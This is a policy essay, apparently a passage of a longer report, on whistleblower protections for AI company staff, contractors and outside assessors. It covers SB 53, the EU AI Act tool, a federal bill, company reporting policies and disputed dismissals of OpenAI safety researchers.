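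Any employee can report a breach of the law, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. A vague framework therefore leaves staff less protected, as well as committing the company to less. If Larkmoor promises in its framework that somebody will read each serious alert within an hour, marking alerts in batches is a breach, and any employee on the night shift can report it. If Larkmoor promises only "appropriate monitoring", the same employees may have to show reasonable cause to believe that people could die in large numbers.

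The whistleblower provisions do not cover contractors. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists their removal among the changes to the bill. Suppose three of the five people who know about the batches are contractors who would report with probability 0.02, while the two employees would report with probability 0.3. If nobody reports, the chance of a problem is then 4.9 percent, compared with 1.8 percent if all five were employees.

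LawAI also points out that a company may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying. This is a serious weakness when only five people know about a problem. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, whereas the limit for other breaches of SB 53 is $1 million. A successful lawsuit would cost the company more, but the employee would have to bring it.

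### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's AI Office opened a direct reporting channel to the regulator at the end of November 2025 for people who work with AI providers, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report suspected violations of the AI Act anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

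An anonymous note saying that "monitoring is broken" gives an investigator little information, but a few replies through the inbox could establish which nights to check. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but they have to give their names.

Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Anyone who used the Commission's tool in its first eight months therefore had to rely more on staying anonymous.

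The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security flaws, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay.

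The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill two of the gaps in California's law by covering contractors and protecting reports of some dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's office also hopes the bill will counter severance and nondisclosure agreements that deter people from approaching the government. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, says that 22 groups signed a letter backing the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. It was still pending in early November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January. Its sponsors come from both parties, so a new version could survive the change of control described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

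Congress could also weaken existing protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on a separate proposal that would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If the proposal replaced all of SB 53 before Congress passed a whistleblower law, employees could lose the anonymous channel with nothing to replace it.

### What companies promise

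Both OpenAI and Anthropic had made promises about internal reporting before California's law took effect. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised that reports about that officer could go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 refers employees to a separate Raising Concerns Policy if they suspect a breach of the framework or have concerns about how the company is carrying it out.

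Anthropic's promise is more specific, since it sets out what happens when the person in charge of the channel is the problem. But both companies focus mainly on whether people are following the policy, so an engineer at Larkmoor who thought an hour was too slow would have no breach to report. Larkmoor's channel should therefore also accept reports that a claim in a safety case is false or that the case omits something.

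The companies also need rules about what staff may tell outside assessors. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR staff employee-like access. It said employees should share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, mentions the agreement but is mainly about what happened at OpenAI without such a rule.

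### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating a leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

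According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Some of them had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

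Two of the fired researchers say OpenAI gave their contact with outside safety groups as the reason. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations.

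Balesni had been trying to persuade AI companies not to adopt designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning. He says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Wang's account is different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She also says that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

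OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The company told the Journal that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published details of the alleged violations. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

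The podcast host Rob Wiblin finds the stated reasons weak, and since each person heard a different one, he thinks they were probably pretexts. The different reasons are not strong evidence of pretext, because an investigation into one leak can uncover three separate breaches. But OpenAI has given outsiders no way to check its version. The company had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

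The dismissals matter to a safety case even if it never becomes clear who is right. What employees report depends on what they think will happen to them, and they have little more information than the public. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak and Wang both have an interest in saying this. OpenAI says that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day.

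An assessor could look for evidence of fear in the company's records. If staff raised 20 concerns in the three months before October and six in the three months after, while the number of incidents stayed the same, fear would be a likely explanation. If the number of concerns stayed about the same, OpenAI's account would be more plausible. Until somebody checks, a case at OpenAI should not rely much on the absence of complaints.

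The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups in November, but on narrower terms than Altman had pledged.

### David Robinson's resignation

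David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained in The Atlantic on 3 October why he had resigned. He had overseen the reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He argued that releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

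Robinson also said that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. This is easier to check than a general complaint about culture, because OpenAI could disprove it by naming such a colleague. thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, as calling the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Agreement from inside the company makes it harder to dismiss Robinson as a disgruntled former employee.

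OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its security and monitoring. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

Someone who resigns to report a problem gives up their job, and the report may reach the public but not the safety case. A reviewer would want to know what Robinson had said internally during those 12 releases and how managers had answered. His departure also leaves OpenAI with one fewer person who can recognise a gap in a safety report. If three of Larkmoor's five witnesses left and nobody who replaced them knew about the batches, there would still be a 5.2 percent chance of a problem when no one reported one, even if the other two were as willing to report as before.

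### Secrets and false alarms

OpenAI has good reason to investigate leaks. A competitor could save months of work by learning how its models are designed, and competitors are not the only threat. The Free Press Journal mentions that a Saudi national was arrested a few weeks earlier, accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. If a safety concern allowed employees to send anything to anybody, someone selling secrets could claim to have one.

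Robinson could criticise the company's culture without revealing how any model works, but sometimes the thing a company keeps secret is itself the danger. Balesni and Korbak were worried about new designs that might hide a model's reasoning, but Anthropic's employees may not discuss model architecture with METR. A company that excludes architecture from such discussions should name somebody else who can hear the details, such as a director with their own technical advisers. Under SB 53, a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that such a design poses a catastrophic danger could also tell the Attorney General.

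The disappearing messages show why staff and assessors need an approved way to talk. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can find on a stolen phone. But they also delete evidence that could clear an employee of leaking. Larkmoor could provide an encrypted channel to its assessors and keep sealed copies that only an outside lawyer may open, and only after a specific allegation. Managers then couldn't browse the messages, and an employee under suspicion wouldn't have to rely on her word alone.

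Larkmoor can limit the disruption from false alarms by starting with a quick check. After a report about the night shift, someone could check the logs within an hour to see whether the team had marked 50 alerts as read in the same second. Larkmoor would pause the product only if the logs supported the report or the danger was too urgent to wait for the check.

The person who raised a false alarm also needs protection. LawAI notes a gap in SB 53. An employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone who honestly but carelessly misread a log might not be protected if the company identified them. Larkmoor's own policy could protect everyone who reports in good faith and punish only those who knew their report was false.

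### Assessors who need to report

Outside assessors may also discover a danger, but LawAI finds that California's SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting one or for helping a government investigation. A developer can punish assessors simply by not inviting them back.

An employee who talks to an assessor may not be protected either. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not list private groups such as METR. Korbak's conversations with METR could therefore be part of his job without being protected disclosures, though concerns he raised with his managers might be protected.

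The federal bill might help an individual assessor who works as a contractor, but METR takes no payment from some of the companies it assesses, so it may not count as a contractor. For now, assessors depend mostly on their agreements with developers, which Charnock and colleagues think should include legal protection. Larkmoor's agreement could let assessors report a serious danger to a named director and the Attorney General without asking permission, and could bar the company from ending the visit in retaliation.

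A duty like Apollo's, to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it, would be particularly harmful on Larkmoor's night shift. A worker who wanted to mention the batches would first have to tell her employer that she was talking to the assessor. It would be better if the assessor could hear her out and then tell Larkmoor about the problem without naming her.
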